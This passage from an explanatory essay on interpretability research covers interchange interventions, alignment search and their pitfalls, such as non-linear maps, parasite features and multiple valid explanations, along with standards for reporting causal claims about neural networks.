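Many tests of other designs show that answers depend on a module, but not that the module acts according to its stated meaning. An interchange intervention is stricter because it tests for one particular output. The network would still output 6 if the neurons assigned to S had no effect, and it would output 9 if they held only x. Over enough pairs, a high score requires both that the answer depends on those neurons and that they act as the partial sum.

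The test also catches some bypasses. If a second copy of x + y reached the output by another route, changing one copy would probably not give 12. But the basic test does not change the remaining neurons, so it can miss influences that the graph omits. *InterpBench* (2024) uses a stricter form of training that also swaps the activity of neurons with no role in the graph and requires the output to stay the same. Its 86 small language-model-style networks score 100 percent on both measures.

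Interchange intervention training can cover the intermediate steps of the computation, whereas Steerling-8B's exact split of each score begins after most of the computation is over. It applies the same standard to unreadable internal states that Sun, Nogueira and colleagues applied to a diagram in the prompt.

### Someone must already know the graph

The main drawback is that a person has to supply the right causal model. This is easy for the pointer task, because the rules define the task. For addition, however, there is no reason to add x and y first. A designer can train a network to add in that order, and the explanation will then be true of the trained network, but it won't show how the original network added.

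When the questions are about the world, the graph can also be wrong. In the hospital example, the arrow from severity to treatment could be wrong. A network that followed a wrong graph perfectly would have a faithful explanation and still give false answers. Training doesn't reveal this error, because the causal model supplies the outputs that are treated as correct for the swaps.

Choosing the alignment also takes effort. In the pointer task, Geiger and colleagues had to assign each digit to the neurons directly above its part of the picture, and they found that layers near the output didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, warns that different alignments can give different results.

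Training may fail even with a known graph and a careful alignment. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs, using the stricter training. For 21 of them, the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. Each program was itself the causal model, so ignorance of the graph can't explain the failures.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to find a causal model without anyone proposing one first. It proves that an existing algorithm can do this under certain assumptions, and tests the algorithm on simulated systems where the answer is known. Its analysis of a network that does arithmetic is only qualitative, so the method can't yet replace knowing the graph.

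Some work uses text closer to everyday language. The Stanford AI Lab reports that models trained partly with this method gave the best results at the time on CEBaB, the benchmark of restaurant reviews, where the task is to estimate how concepts such as food quality affect another model's prediction. That is still far from training a large language model to follow a checked causal graph when it answers a question such as why a town flooded.

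### When the map does the calculation

Researchers can also use interchange interventions on a network they haven't retrained, but they first have to find where it holds each variable. This is difficult because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search solves this by learning a map that converts the neurons' activity into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of those coordinates between two runs and converts the result back into neuron activity. Training adjusts only the map, so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the causal model's as often as possible.

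Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some internal state that produces it. These assumptions are fairly mild for language models.

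The three-number example shows why the result holds. If a layer preserves x and y, a sufficiently complex map can compute x + y from them. If some internal state makes the network output 12, the map can also find that state. The experimenter would then see a perfect match even if the network never calculated a partial sum.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a complex map, even untrained models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100 percent of swaps. These models can't do the task, so the match can't explain how they do it.

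One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the coordinates but can't perform complicated calculations. With linear maps, the match for the largest Pythia model they tested improved during training roughly as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. But researchers who mainly use linear maps will mostly find linear variables, and small networks have provided non-linear examples. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their own preference for linear maps.

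Testing the map on new material is probably a better safeguard. The complex map did badly when the test sentences contained only names that were not in its training data. A map that had located a real variable should have worked whether the name was "Maria" or "Juana".

The objection is weaker against interchange intervention training as Geiger and colleagues use it. They choose the neurons in advance and swap their activity directly, so no learned map can do the calculation. They train the network to fit the causal model, and the network itself then has to produce the right output.

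### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that restricting the map does not fully solve the problem. Its example is a hypothetical test of whether a language model uses a person's gender to choose between "is" and "are", so that "The man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" leads to "are". No competent model does this. But suppose one neuron records gender and has no effect on anything, while another part of the network controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

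In an invented example, the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The verb part is −0.5 for both sentences, and a negative value makes the model write "is". A linear map can combine the two into one diagonal coordinate. Copying that coordinate from the "woman" run into the "man" run raises both values by 1. Gender becomes 0 and the verb part becomes +0.5, so the model writes "are". The swap succeeds, although the gender neuron has no effect and neither sentence needed a plural verb.

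Sutter, Yao and colleagues found features of this kind in trained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching a causal model under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

In the invented example, the gender neuron ends up at 0, a value no real sentence produces. Comparing swapped states with natural ones would reveal the problem here, though it may be less obvious in a real network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which an unnatural state activates a normally inactive pathway, so the experimenter may be explaining a mechanism that operates only because of the intervention.

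### Many explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network has only one explanation that passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

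The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search extensively. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of alignments but didn't solve the problem of multiple explanations.

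XOR has only four possible inputs, so coincidences happen easily, as with the three partial sums that all gave 12. A richer task allows more swaps that could separate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but a circuit only has to reproduce the outputs, a weaker requirement than passing interchange interventions. They acknowledge that large language models may differ, but reasonably ask anyone who thinks so to show why.

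They also consider whether having several explanations matters. For someone who only wants to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be enough. Having several matters more to someone who wants to repair a particular step, since two explanations can place that step in different neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

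### Combining partial explanations

Sometimes no single causal model fits. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2-small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, x, y and z, without prescribing an order, then searched each layer with linear maps. Up to the fourth layer, they could find x, y and z separately. By the eleventh, they could find only the total. In between, x + y matched only some of the swaps, but it fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y.

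A causal model with the total as its only variable fitted every layer perfectly, but it is useless as an explanation because it implies only that the network's answer depends on something that determines the answer.

A partial match is hard to interpret, because a causal model for which 70 percent of swaps succeed could be mostly right or quite misleading. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) dealt with this by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different inputs to different causal models, so one sum might be matched with a model that computes x + y as an intermediate step and another with a model that computes y + z. Inputs that fit none of these models go to the uninformative model. The researchers report both the interchange accuracy and the share of inputs that have an informative explanation.

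On a second task, with 64 logical formulas, single models explained at most half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed. Two combinations explained 75 and 88 percent. When one swap in five could fail, every model explained all the inputs, so the share explained depends heavily on the accuracy required.

Combining models describes the network more faithfully than forcing one model onto every input. However, the procedure chooses the inputs for each model using the same swaps that it later counts as successes, so some of the improvement may come from that selection. It also groups the inputs without giving a reason, so a user still wouldn't know why the network handled 2 + 7 + 4 differently from 3 + 7 + 4.

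### What a verified explanation would report

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things with every claim about a network's internals: the quantity they estimated, the interventions they allowed, and the explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. Whether two explanations can be distinguished depends on the experiments available. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

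They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supported. A common example is calling something "the circuit" for a behaviour after showing only that changing it affects the behaviour. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) similarly calls for researchers to state their assumptions, such as that copying activity between runs doesn't activate a dormant circuit.

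Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by whether it works on a useful test task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would fail on them. This seems right for anyone who plans to rely on an explanation outside the test conditions.

Suppose a designer uses interchange training to make a network add x and y before z. A report on it might look like this, with invented results:

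| What to report | Three-number network |
|---|---|
| Causal model | S = x + y; answer = S + z |
| Alignment | One group of neurons in layer 5 for S and another for z, both chosen before training |
| Quantity estimated | Share of swaps after which the network gives the causal model's answer |
| Interventions allowed | Swaps of S or z between runs on numbers from 1 to 10, and swaps of neurons with no assigned role |
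| Result on new combinations | 99 percent of swaps of S and z match; 98 percent of the other swaps leave the answer unchanged |
| Failures | Mostly sums above 25 |
| Explanations not told apart | Different codes for S, and different ways of calculating it |

These averages don't show why the network answered 6 to 1 + 2 + 3. To find out, the experimenter should keep 1, 2, 3 as the base and try many sources. The source 4, 5, 6 is a weak choice because the predicted output is 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first. With 5, 7, 4, the predicted outputs are 15 for x + y, 11 for x + z and 12 for y + z. If the network answers 15, and other sources also give the results predicted for x + y, then "it added 1 and 2, then added 3" is a well-supported explanation of the 6.

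Every swap would come out the same if the neurons held twice the partial sum and later layers halved it, but that difference hardly matters to a user. How the network got from 1 and 2 to 3 could matter more, since it might use a rough estimate and a separate last digit, as Claude did with 36 + 59. To find out, the designer would have to add the estimate and the last digit to the causal model as variables and swap those as well.
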